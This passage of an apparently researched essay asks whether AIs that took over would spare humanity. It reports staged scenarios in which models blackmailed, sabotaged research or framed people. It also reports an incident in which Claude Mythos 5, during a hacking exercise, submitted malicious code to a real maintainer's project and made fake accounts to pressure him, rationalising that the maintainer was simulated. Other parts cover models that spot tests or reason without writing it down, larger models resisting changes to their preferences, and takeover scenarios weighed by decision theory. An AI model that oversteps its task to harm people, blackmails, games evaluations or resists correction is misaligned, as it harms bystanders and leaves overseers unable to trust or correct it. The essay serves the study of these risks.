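This result does not show whether the models have slight kindness or none, because they had a great deal at stake. The executive was about to end their work on the goal in their instructions, and both an indifferent agent and one with only a trillionth of kindness would let one person die to prevent that. These scenarios are closer to the position of a weak AI that is still fighting for power than to that of one that has already taken over. To tell slight kindness from indifference, an experiment would have to let the model save someone while barely setting back its goal, and make the rescue optional.

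The purpose of the blackmail exercise also makes its result harder to interpret. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". A vivid demonstration can still be real, but its rates are not estimates of how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

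Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think Claude treated these prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the experiments partly measured models' predictions of how fictional AIs behave. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model with real power could act out the same story.

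### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

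During the exercise, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restarting the model from the point just before the attack, with a summary of its own work and a simulated internet. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

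After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This result is the closest of these to showing indifference to people. A prohibition changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but information about who would be harmed had no effect. However, the harm was to someone's software rather than anyone's life, and a model that gave slight weight to people but much more to finishing its task would have behaved the same way.

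Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the same conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task. A wholly indifferent agent would not need an excuse, so a norm against hurting real people may have weakly influenced the model. Or the model may only have learned that acceptable reasoning includes an excuse.

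Other models had similar problems. The team reported results for seven models in replays of the incident. All except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, with the results below.

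| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
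| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the reasons they gave suggest that GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had found a way. The improvement in the newer Claude models' scores may reflect better values or recognition of the test, since they suspected that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better if it believed the targets were real, as it said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

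### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Part of Christiano's case is that developers try to make AIs kind. Kutasov and colleagues tested how well this works in three staged scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced this to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

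The team matched that last result with a 28th of the data by training the model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

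This is the best experimental support for Christiano in this group, because what the model learned from giving advice changed what it did when it faced the temptation itself. It weakens the idea that today's methods can only teach a model to imitate good behaviour in situations its developers anticipated. But an AI can refuse to blackmail someone because it respects rules or human oversight, without caring much about the victim. After a takeover the AIs would already have broken those rules, so how they treated people would depend on whether they cared about them.

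The same study shows that a good score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on imitations of the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in very different situations. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, goes further in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if a few methods carry over to new situations much better than the rest. Even those methods have carried over only from conversations to staged office scenarios, a much smaller change than from an office to a world that an AI has taken over.

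### From today's models to a superintelligence

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks highly of some current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want and what an average human would want, if each knew more and had thought for longer. He finds it a close call and would probably pick Claude. If he is right about that model, it might well spare people. But he is very worried about later systems, and no experiment has tested his view of Claude.

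More capable models could behave better or worse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and that attacks became more frequent with each new OpenAI model they tested. This may be partly because more capable models met fewer practical obstacles. A superintelligence would meet hardly any, so if a model refrains only because an attack looks difficult, its restraint is weak evidence of what its successor would do.

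Researchers may also find it harder to learn why a model acts as it does. The AISI investigation relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. His team therefore wants to inspect models' internal activity directly.

It is even harder to test whether any care would last. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which is roughly what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But a successor that resisted such a reversal would preserve a dislike of people, or a version of kindness that no human would want, as firmly as real concern for them.

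## Decision theory: simulations, acausal trade and reputation as reasons to spare people

An AI that doesn't care about people and has no use for their work might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. After a takeover, the reward would have to come from someone beyond the AI's reach, such as aliens, or people in another part of reality where humanity had kept control. They might not need to offer much, because leaving Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually own.

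### Mercy as a test

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that people could influence a hostile AI by making it doubt that its world was real. Bostrom discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence* and called it "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation may try to please whoever it imagines is running it, even if no simulation exists.

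David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turned this into a detailed plan.

1. Humanity, or a species like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. They are realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
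3. When a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation, the simulators watch what it does.
4. The AI passes the test if it stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
5. The simulators give an AI that passes 10 planets in the real universe. They stop one that fails, and the best it can hope for is a server to run on.

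An AI that has really taken over sees the same things as one in a test, so it can't tell which it is. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that it is in a test with a reward of *R* planets, and that leaving people alone would lose it one planet if its world is real. It does better by sparing them if

*pR* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*R* + 1).

With a reward of 10 planets, the AI should spare people if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi would give only two planets to an AI that left just some people alive and free, or that killed everyone but ran them as uploads. For a reward of two planets to justify either choice, the AI would need to think the chance is above 1/3.

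This calculation doesn't require an unusual theory of rational choice. The AI only has to be unsure whether it is in a simulation and compare the likely results of its actions, much as a driver slows down because there might be a speed camera. Once it has settled thousands of galaxies, though, it may conclude that its world is real because nobody would bother to simulate so much. Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to change its code before it becomes much smarter or starts to investigate whether its world is real.

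The AI might also lose more than one planet by sparing people, since doing so could delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would deprive it of at most a hundred-millionth of the universe it could reach, even if aliens were expanding towards it from 100 million light years away. He would offer such an AI a ten-millionth as a reward, which again gives a threshold of 1/11. His figure for the loss looks a little low. If two civilisations expand at nearly the speed of light and meet halfway, a year's delay by one of them moves the border by half a light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the late starter loses about three parts in a hundred million. For the same reward to justify that loss, the AI would need to put the chance that it is being tested above 23%.

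An AI that cared only about its own survival might accept even more demanding terms. Matolcsi suggested that the simulators guarantee its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human values and protects it. It would have a 50% chance of surviving if it merely left people alone, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly. Suppose the AI thought it was equally likely to be real or simulated, and was certain it would survive if real. Its overall chance of survival would then be at most 62.5% if it harmed people needlessly and 100% if it gave up power. Greenblatt objected that anybody with enough computers could make such an AI a similar offer, so the humans' offer would have many competitors. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of his plan was less likely to work.

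### Trade without contact

Matolcsi thinks his plan is basically a form of acausal trade. In a simple example of such a trade, two people are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each has a button that takes $1 from its owner and gives the other person $10. If both press, each gains $9, and if neither does, they get nothing.

According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice would cause. Pressing your button doesn't make the other person press theirs, so you both keep your dollars. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should also consider what its choice is evidence of. If the two of you think alike, your decision to press is good evidence that the other person is pressing too. Suppose their choice matches yours with probability *a*. You expect 10*a* − 1 dollars if you press and 10(1 − *a*) if you don't, so pressing is better if *a* is above 55%.

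Pressing is also the right choice under two other theories. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of every copy or accurate model of its reasoning. Under updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed, an agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in.

The two people don't need to be alike if each can predict the other. You could decide to press only if you predict that the other person will press, and that they will do so only because they predict the same about you. Neither of you would then gain by cheating, because a person who was going to cheat would get nothing.

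In Matolcsi's case, the traders may be in different branches of reality. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, so humanity may keep control in some branches and lose it in others. Humans who keep control can't send anything to a branch where an AI has won, but they can make paperclips in their own. If that AI wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches, it might spare Earth in its branch in return. Greenblatt thinks the trade could work even without many worlds, if the AI reasons updatelessly and would have given humanity a reasonable chance of keeping control before it learned the outcome.

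A little algebra shows why the two plans are so similar. Suppose people win in a share *q* of worlds. In each one they run *N* simulations and pay *R* planets in every simulation where the AI spares people. In the remaining worlds, sparing people loses the AI *C* planets. An AI trying to work out where it is counts *qN* simulated copies of itself for every 1 − *q* real ones, so it spares people if

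*qNR* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

An AI that maximises paperclips across all worlds reaches the same condition, because it gains *qNR* in total and gives up (1 − *q*)*C*. Only the total reward matters, so a million simulations with a reward of 10 planets each are worth as much to either AI as one simulation with a reward of 10 million planets.

Soares made a related point in the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose people win in only one world in a billion but run a trillion simulations there. The odds are then 1,000 to 1 that any given AI is in a simulation. But the winners own only a billionth of everything, so they could never offer AIs enough to give up the whole universe. Soares accepted that the winners could easily offer enough for one planet once he noticed how little Matolcsi was asking for.

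In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that a good decision theory doesn't make an AI generous, because the AI would trade only when it got more of what it wants. Suppose people asked an AI for half the universe and promised to reward it with 1% of the universe from their share. The AI would end up with 51% instead of 100%, so it would refuse. Matolcsi avoids this problem by having humans reward the AI in worlds where humans have won. His plan is less of a trick than his title suggests, since those humans must give up real planets to save people in worlds where the AI won.

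Accurately predicting what the AI would do could replace simulating it, and would avoid creating a mind that might suffer. But an AI that reasons causally has no reason to respond to a distant prediction, so Matolcsi would still run the simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons this way.

### Seventy-five tosses of a coin

Soares doubts that the survivors could offer enough in trade. A 20% chance that humanity keeps control may reflect our uncertainty rather than the share of branches in which it does. Someone who hasn't seen a bridge's plans may give it an even chance of holding a heavy lorry, but it will probably hold in nearly all branches or collapse in nearly all of them. If alignment is much too hard for our civilisation, almost every branch that starts from today could end in a takeover.

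Suppose humanity needed as much luck to survive as 75 coin tosses all landing heads. It would then survive in 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches, or about one in 4 × 10²². Soares calculates that if the AI values every bit of matter equally, the survivors could hardly obtain a single star for people in the other branches, even by trading away everything they had. With Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies and 100 billion stars in each, they would reach that limit at about 71 tosses.

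Keeping people alive on Earth might take more resources than the survivors have much sooner than that. A month's delay would cause the AI to lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, so the survivors would no longer have enough to compensate it beyond about 36 tosses. For a year's delay, the limit is about 32.

Soares said that how much luck humanity would need depends on when the lucky branches split from ours, and he did not offer 75 as an estimate. If they split in the last few weeks, the survivors remember us and want to help, but there are hardly any of them. If they split generations ago, there may be many more survivors, but they also have other people to save and less reason to choose us.

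Greenblatt and Matolcsi replied that 75 tosses is far too pessimistic for branches that split within a lifetime. Greenblatt pointed out that Soares's birth depended on a little quantum luck. If Soares's work reduces the chance of a takeover by even one in 10 billion, a single lucky toss around the time he was conceived could make that much difference. Soares agreed that 75 tosses could change a great deal over 50 years, because different people would be born. He still guessed that if Earth is doomed, saving it starting from today would take more than 75 tosses.

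Greenblatt's example shows only that 2⁻⁷⁵ is too low, and he admits that a survival rate of one in 10 billion would make trade difficult. At that rate, the survivors would have to give up about a sixth of everything they owned in exchange for a month's delay, and a year's delay would take more than they had.

Matolcsi would therefore include civilisations much like ours that split off as long as 200 years ago. He also suggests ways to design the simulations for an AI that reasons about where it probably is. The simulators could make some simulated civilisations less competent than their own, so that an AI that takes over easily would suspect that more capable humans existed outside. They could also put simulated Earths in much smaller universes, so that the AI would expect the real one to be vastly richer. An AI that calculated that humanity never had a chance would then have to consider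 whether the simulators had designed its world to make it think so.

Habryka calls this kind of trade a multiplier on humanity's success. The more often people solve alignment, the more branches they can rescue, but if they never solve it, they can't rescue any.

### Would the survivors pay?

Even survivors with plenty of resources might not know what to offer AIs in exchange for sparing people, because, as Soares points out, misaligned AIs won't all have the same goal. For example, people might survive in 1% of branches, while AIs make paperclips in another 1% and giant gold obelisks in another 1%. One commenter supposed that it would take 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, which allows about 10³⁰ different AIs, far too many for one civilisation to trade with.

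Matolcsi replies that survivors in each branch could use a quantum event to pick one AI at random. An AI that wins in one failed branch in 10³⁰ would then be compensated in about one successful branch in 10³⁰. Both sides shrink by the same factor, so the deal is as good for the AI as before.

Soares also doubted that survivors could pick out the AIs that really arose from a much larger collection that merely seemed plausible. He compared this to guessing where every particle in a gas is, when there are vastly more plausible arrangements than real ones. He withdrew the objection after he and Matolcsi continued the argument in private while negotiating a bet. The survivors could, for example, wait until a nearby species was about to build a misaligned AI and use that one. He also accepted that even if they simulated AIs that never existed, a real AI could still benefit from accepting their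 offer as long as it couldn't tell the difference.

If an AI wanted something that no decent person would provide, Matolcsi would look for a substitute. For example, if an AI loved hunting foxes, he might offer it 30 planets instead of 10 on condition that it hunted robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. He accepts that he might find no acceptable deal with some AIs, and those AIs would then have no reason to cooperate.

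People who had already won might also prefer to keep their planets for themselves. Soares guesses that one large happy civilisation is worth more than two smaller ones, because people in the same place can do more together. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to be persuaded. If today's eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it, which is about the share he thinks a year's delay would lose.

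Wei Dai asked why they would keep such a promise once they were safe. He compared it to a child's promise to spend all their future wealth on comic books, which they will probably ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of it. Dai thought people who wanted to fill the universe with good lives would find even that small share harder to give up than rich people do today, because they would have a good use for every planet.

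The AI doesn't need to be certain that the survivors will keep their promise. Alexey Turchin suggested that it would put the chance at one half. That would raise the threshold in the original example from 1/11 to 1/6, since a promise of 10 planets would be worth only five. A greater danger is that people might promise too much. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking carefully about the plan later, because acausal trade might also expose people to threats from other agents.

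### Would the AI suspect the right simulators?

Soares expects an AI to be able to tell when it has reached the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than a simulation can offer, so an AI could try calculations too large for a simulator to fake. Matolcsi replies that the simulators could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thinking, or use a real planet with a fake sky. In any case, an AI that began running such checks before it had made itself safe would fail the test.

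The AI might believe it was in a simulation but not expect the simulators to reward it for sparing people. They might instead reward it for making corkscrews, or for achieving its own goals as well as possible. If it thought these rewards were as likely as a reward for mercy, they could cancel out. Matolcsi thinks an AI that finds itself on Earth just as people are building advanced AI would naturally suspect that those people's descendants were running the simulation, since they have an obvious reason to be interested in that moment.

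Another commenter asked whether crows had a similar claim on us, since in some other history their descendants might have built a superintelligence that is now testing how humans treat birds. Matolcsi doubts this, because no crow has ever feared extinction and hoped that its descendants would one day arrange to prevent it, whereas many people now fear extinction from AI. His post is a small piece of evidence that humans might run such tests, and he says he wrote it mainly to give AIs this evidence. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) also addresses future AIs, explaining why exterminating humanity would not serve their interests.

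A victorious AI could also run simulations to reassure its younger self, and Lucius Bushnaq gives a formula for this. Suppose people have a one-in-1,000 chance of winning and would run a million simulations if they did. If the AI also ran a million after winning, its younger self would be 99.9% sure that it wasn't in a human simulation.

That wouldn't be enough to defeat Matolcsi's plan, however. The younger AI would be almost sure it wasn't in the real world, because the victorious AI's simulations would outnumber reality a million to one. But if those simulations neither rewarded nor punished it, it could ignore them when deciding what to do. It would still be about 1,000 times more likely to be in a simulation run by humans than in reality, so mercy would still be the better choice. To change that, the victorious AI would have to reward its simulated copies for killing people, which would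 use up resources it wanted for other things. Bushnaq himself doubts such an arms race would happen. He thinks a sensible AI would consider only people's chance of winning and how much they would offer.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt prefers a broader arrangement in which civilisations insure one another. In his example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. The inhabitants agree that any planet that keeps control will give up to a thousandth of its resources to the AIs elsewhere in exchange for not killing people. The inhabitants then die only if all three planets lose control, so their risk falls from 50% to 12.5%. With 10 planets, it would be about 0.1%.

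A planet that has won no longer needs the insurance, so it needs some other reason to keep its side of the agreement. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difficulty. An excellent predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for $100. A causal reasoner refuses, because paying can't bring any money back. An updateless reasoner pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. Likewise, the winning planets keep their side of the agreement because they would have wanted it before they knew how things would turn out.

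Many people find this hard to accept. Anthony DiGiovanni, who joined the discussion, cares only about the real world and sees no reason to act as if he also cared about worlds that might have been. Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he knows of no specific alternative he likes better. A winning civilisation could also honour the trade out of kindness.

Soares thinks humanity would be a bad risk for the other civilisations in an insurance pool, like a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to join a pool against cancer. The civilisations' risks may also be linked. If alignment is equally likely to be manageable for everyone like us or impossible for everyone like us, each civilisation has a 50% chance of failing no matter how many join. They would all fail together, so none would be left to help the others.

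Greenblatt replied that even if the facts turned out badly, more than 0.1% of civilisations that now look about as competent as ours would probably still keep control. At 0.1%, each survivor would have to rescue 999 others. If saving each one took a billionth of a universe's resources, the survivor would give up about a millionth of its own. Greenblatt thought people who badly wanted to avoid death would gladly agree to that. Soares was less sure that so many would survive, and thought the AI might get better offers.

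James Faville, another participant, pointed out that people today can't make such agreements, because they can't find or predict the other parties. A friendly superintelligence would have to make them on people's behalf, in the worlds where people succeeded in building one. He guessed, without giving a model, that humanity has about a 30% chance of surviving a takeover to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance, assuming that nothing that takes fewer resources saves it.

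### Cooperation with strangers who think alike

Caspar Oesterheld set out the idea of *evidential cooperation in large worlds* in 2017. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains a great many agents who reason in nearly the same way but want different things. When one of them decides to help the others while giving up little itself, its decision is evidence that the others are deciding the same way. A paperclip-maker that took some account of what those distant agents wanted could therefore expect more paperclips elsewhere, without having to identify a partner or predict what it would do.

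Suppose the AI does *k* units' worth of good, by the other agents' standards, for each unit of resources it gives up, and that they are similarly efficient when they help it. If its choice to help raises the probability that they help by *r*, it expects to gain *rk* units for each unit it gives up, so it should help if *rk* is greater than 1. The number of agents cancels out because each one divides its help among all the others. With a correlation of 1% (*r* = 0.01), *k* would have to be greater than 100.

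Sparing people might be such an opportunity, since it would take very few resources and many evolved beings might care about it a great deal. But the AI would be trying to satisfy a population of distant agents, some of whom might prefer that it use those resources differently. The AI would also have to accept evidential decision theory or something close to it, and believe that powerful agents with very different goals reason as it does. Faville puts the chance that people would survive through something like this at 15%.

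### Aliens who might buy people

A misaligned AI might one day meet aliens and sell people to them. This would be ordinary trade, so even an AI that uses causal decision theory could plan for it. The AI would only have to think that aliens might pay for people, and then keep people to sell.

It could do that with very few resources by scanning people's brains before killing them. Greenblatt thinks that running the scans later would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe's resources. The prospect of a sale is therefore a much better reason to keep records of people than to keep them alive. Whether a stored person has survived is a separate question. Aliens might offer more for a living Earth, but the AI would have to weigh the extra against what it would lose by slowing its expansion.

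The AI would probably have to wait a long time for aliens to pay it. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have reached Earth already. If both sides expanded at close to the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by one part in a million each year would value a payment 50 million years away at about 2 × 10⁻²² of its full value, so only an extraordinarily patient AI would care about a sale to aliens.

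Soares considers buyers of this kind more likely than trade between branches. After his discussion with Matolcsi, he came to see the simulation plan as a complicated version of the same transaction, since aliens who could hide from a young AI and reward it for mercy could instead introduce themselves and buy the people directly. Matolcsi still wanted simulations too, because they would give an AI a reason to be merciful even if it discovered that no friendly aliens were within reach.

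However, the buyers might not be kind. Soares thinks that if people had any future after such a sale, it would probably be "weird rather than nice", because friendly aliens would be only a few of the possible bidders. Greenblatt notes that an AI can sell copies of the same records to any number of buyers. A kind buyer therefore wouldn't have to outbid the others to rescue somebody, but it also couldn't stop another buyer from doing something terrible with a copy.

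### Reputation among powerful beings

An AI might also worry about what others would think of it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that there may already be powerful beings in the universe or beyond it, such as older superintelligences, the creators of our simulation, or gods. He suggests that this "cosmic host" may have norms or agreements that newcomers would be wise to respect. He mainly uses the idea to argue that humans should try to build a superintelligence that would be a good citizen among such beings, but a misaligned AI that expected to meet them would have a similar reason to be careful.

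If an AI killed the species that created it, an older civilisation might treat it as a danger to its neighbours, or punish it to discourage others. Sparing people would take so little that even a small risk of such a response might be enough reason for the AI to do it. As with the alien buyers, the AI could conclude this through ordinary causal reasoning if it thought other civilisations would eventually find out what it had done.

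Bostrom's argument would protect people only if the older beings cared how newcomers treat the weak. An AI that kills powerless creatures may still keep every agreement with its equals, and a host made up of AIs that had killed their own creators might not mind. The host might even have norms that count against humans, for example if it disapproved of how they treat animals. The argument gives the AI a reason to find out what the host wants, but very little reason to expect that the host wants people spared.

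### The kind of AI that would listen

| Possible source of a reward or penalty | What the AI has to believe | Could a causal reasoner be persuaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans testing it in a simulation | It may be in one of their tests | Yes |
| Aliens it meets later | They may pay for people or records | Yes |
| Powerful beings who judge newcomers | They may find out what it did and object | Yes |
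| Humans in other branches who only predict it | They will pay if they predict mercy | No |
| Civilisations that insure one another | They will pay after they have won | Only if they also run simulations |
| Distant agents who reason alike | Its own choice is evidence of theirs | No |

Nobody knows what decision theory an AI that took over would follow. Habryka and Greenblatt expect an AI that took simulation arguments seriously to have moved beyond causal decision theory, partly because a causal reasoner could lose everything it owned to others who simulated it. Matolcsi thinks they are too confident, and that the first AI to take over could be as inconsistent as people are.

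The AI might also ignore these arguments. Matolcsi admits that it could refuse to give up a real planet for simulators it had never seen, as many shrewd politicians would. Another participant complained that humans find the arguments confusing and then assume an AI will be confused in the same way. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the arguments as a prediction. But an AI that had thought them through might still decide that sparing people was worth giving up so little, and Matolcsi claims only that the arguments make a chance of extinction above 80% hard to defend.

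The rewards would do little to restrain an AI during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce his reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed, so an AI that killed half of humanity would lose five of its 10 planets. But if killing them raised its chance of winning the real universe by even one in a trillion, that would be worth about two billion stars to it. Greenblatt adds that an AI may not yet be able to predict what distant traders would do during a takeover. If they knew that its early decisions didn't depend on their offer, they would have no reason to reward those decisions. Matolcsi therefore agrees with Christiano that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, even though he expects an AI that had won to have good reason to spare the rest.

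## Philosophical analysis: survival without power

If AIs spared people after a takeover, the survivors might live in a fenced reserve on a ruined planet, or they might live for thousands of years in health and luxury while the AIs settled other galaxies. Writers call both outcomes disempowerment, although nearly everyone would prefer the second.

### Four things people could lose

"Disempowerment" covers four things people could lose, and they could lose some while keeping others. Welfare is how well their lives go. Daily freedom is their ability to decide where to live, what to do all day and whom to spend it with. Collective self-government is their power to make the rules they live under. Their share of the future is how much of the reachable universe's resources they control.

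| How people live | Welfare | Daily freedom | Self-government | Share of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a bare reserve that the AIs ignore | Poor | Some | Yes, inside the fence | None |
| In a comfortable enclosure | Good | Little | None | None |
| In luxury on a planet that the AIs run | Very good | Wide | None | Tiny |
| On an Earth that people run, in a galaxy that the AIs run | Good | Wide | Yes, on Earth | Tiny |

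The last column hardly varies, because AIs with effectively all power would control nearly everything. But even a tiny share left to people could be enormous. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, or 250 stars for every person now alive. By comparison, an AI that only kept Earth habitable would leave people a tiny fraction of the light of one star.

### What follows from an AI's power

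Writers on takeover usually argue that AIs could gain vast power, but only assume that people would lose theirs. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales examines that assumption in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025). He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. AIs dominate people if they hold illegitimate power over them. AIs incapacitate people if they destroy people's ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. AIs disenfranchise humanity if people no longer influence the shape of civilisation.

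Bales rejects the argument that people must lose if AIs gain power, because it confuses two meanings of "power". The argument assumes that whenever somebody gains power, somebody else loses it. This is true of power over others, since nobody can be a master without a servant, but somebody can gain power to do things without anyone else losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and leave everyone else healthier. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts that AIs will seek power to do things, so it doesn't directly follow that people would lose anything.

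People could still be harmed in two ways. First, AIs might want to control them, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This motive exists only in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where AIs are strong enough to control people but weak enough to need or fear them. An AI might pass through this zone and then leave people alone. Even inside it, the AI might do better by hiring people than by forcing them to work. Second, AIs could take the resources people live on, even if they had no interest in people. In both cases, the damage depends heavily on whether the AIs' goals are open-ended.

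In Bales's own example, the last row of the table, people keep most of Earth's resources and could build a flourishing society, but they have no say in what happens across the rest of the Milky Way. AIs might accept this out of slight concern for people, or because people still had weapons terrible enough to make Earth not worth seizing. But if people could deter the AIs that way, the takeover would arguably be incomplete.

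Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AIs are vastly more capable than people and have open-ended goals. He finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative, so he calls the matter unsettled. Assuming a successful takeover settles part of it, because AIs would then be able to control people. Many republican philosophers would count that as domination even if the AIs never used the ability. The only exception he mentions is that AIs might build institutions that stopped any of them from abusing people. This leaves open whether the survivors would live well or run their own affairs locally.

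### Rich lives on a small share

Vladimir Nesov is more optimistic about how the survivors would live. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he compares how a superintelligence would treat people with how people treat animals. Humans tend to let a species die out when preserving it takes a lot of money or coordination, and farm animals suffer as a side effect of being useful. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would gain nothing by treating them badly. To preserve them, it would need only about as much goodwill as humans would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we probably wouldn't let die if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. He thinks training on human writing might plausibly give an AI that much goodwill.

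Nesov expects that a superintelligence that set resources aside for people would use those resources about as well as anyone could, which might include leaving people some hard problems to solve for themselves. He also doesn't think its control would have to feel like coercion. People obey the laws of physics in every detail without thinking that physics makes their decisions for them. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could change how it treats people.

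The argument gives a good reason not to expect AIs to exploit people, but less reason to expect that people would live comfortably. One reader of Nesov's post objected that people would not get to choose the kind of existence they were given, which might be only storage space for their brain scans.

Even in the best case, people's small share would limit what they could become. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs' would not have enough. Long after the stars had burned out, people's resources would shrink further, and there would have to be fewer people or shorter lives. Nesov thinks people could avoid much of this loss. If they took 1,000 years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, they might keep far more of the universe than AIs would give them within the next 10 years.

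### Is comfortable powerlessness a catastrophe?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would welcome this. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster however kind the owners were.

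Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does so. An AI that consulted people and always did what they asked would therefore still dominate them, because they could do nothing if it stopped. They could not overthrow a superintelligence as citizens can, in the end, overthrow a government. Sparrow also expects that people would try to please the AI, much as pets try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react.

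In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck replies that the same argument would count against God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anybody's life, and nobody could remove him from power, yet many people hope that such a God exists. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to protect its luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that might become a threat. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attacks, while an AI that could act against them would step in. Luck thinks the second AI is better, so people should want a little less than complete freedom. He compares this to parenthood, since parents dominate their children but should leave them as free as they can.

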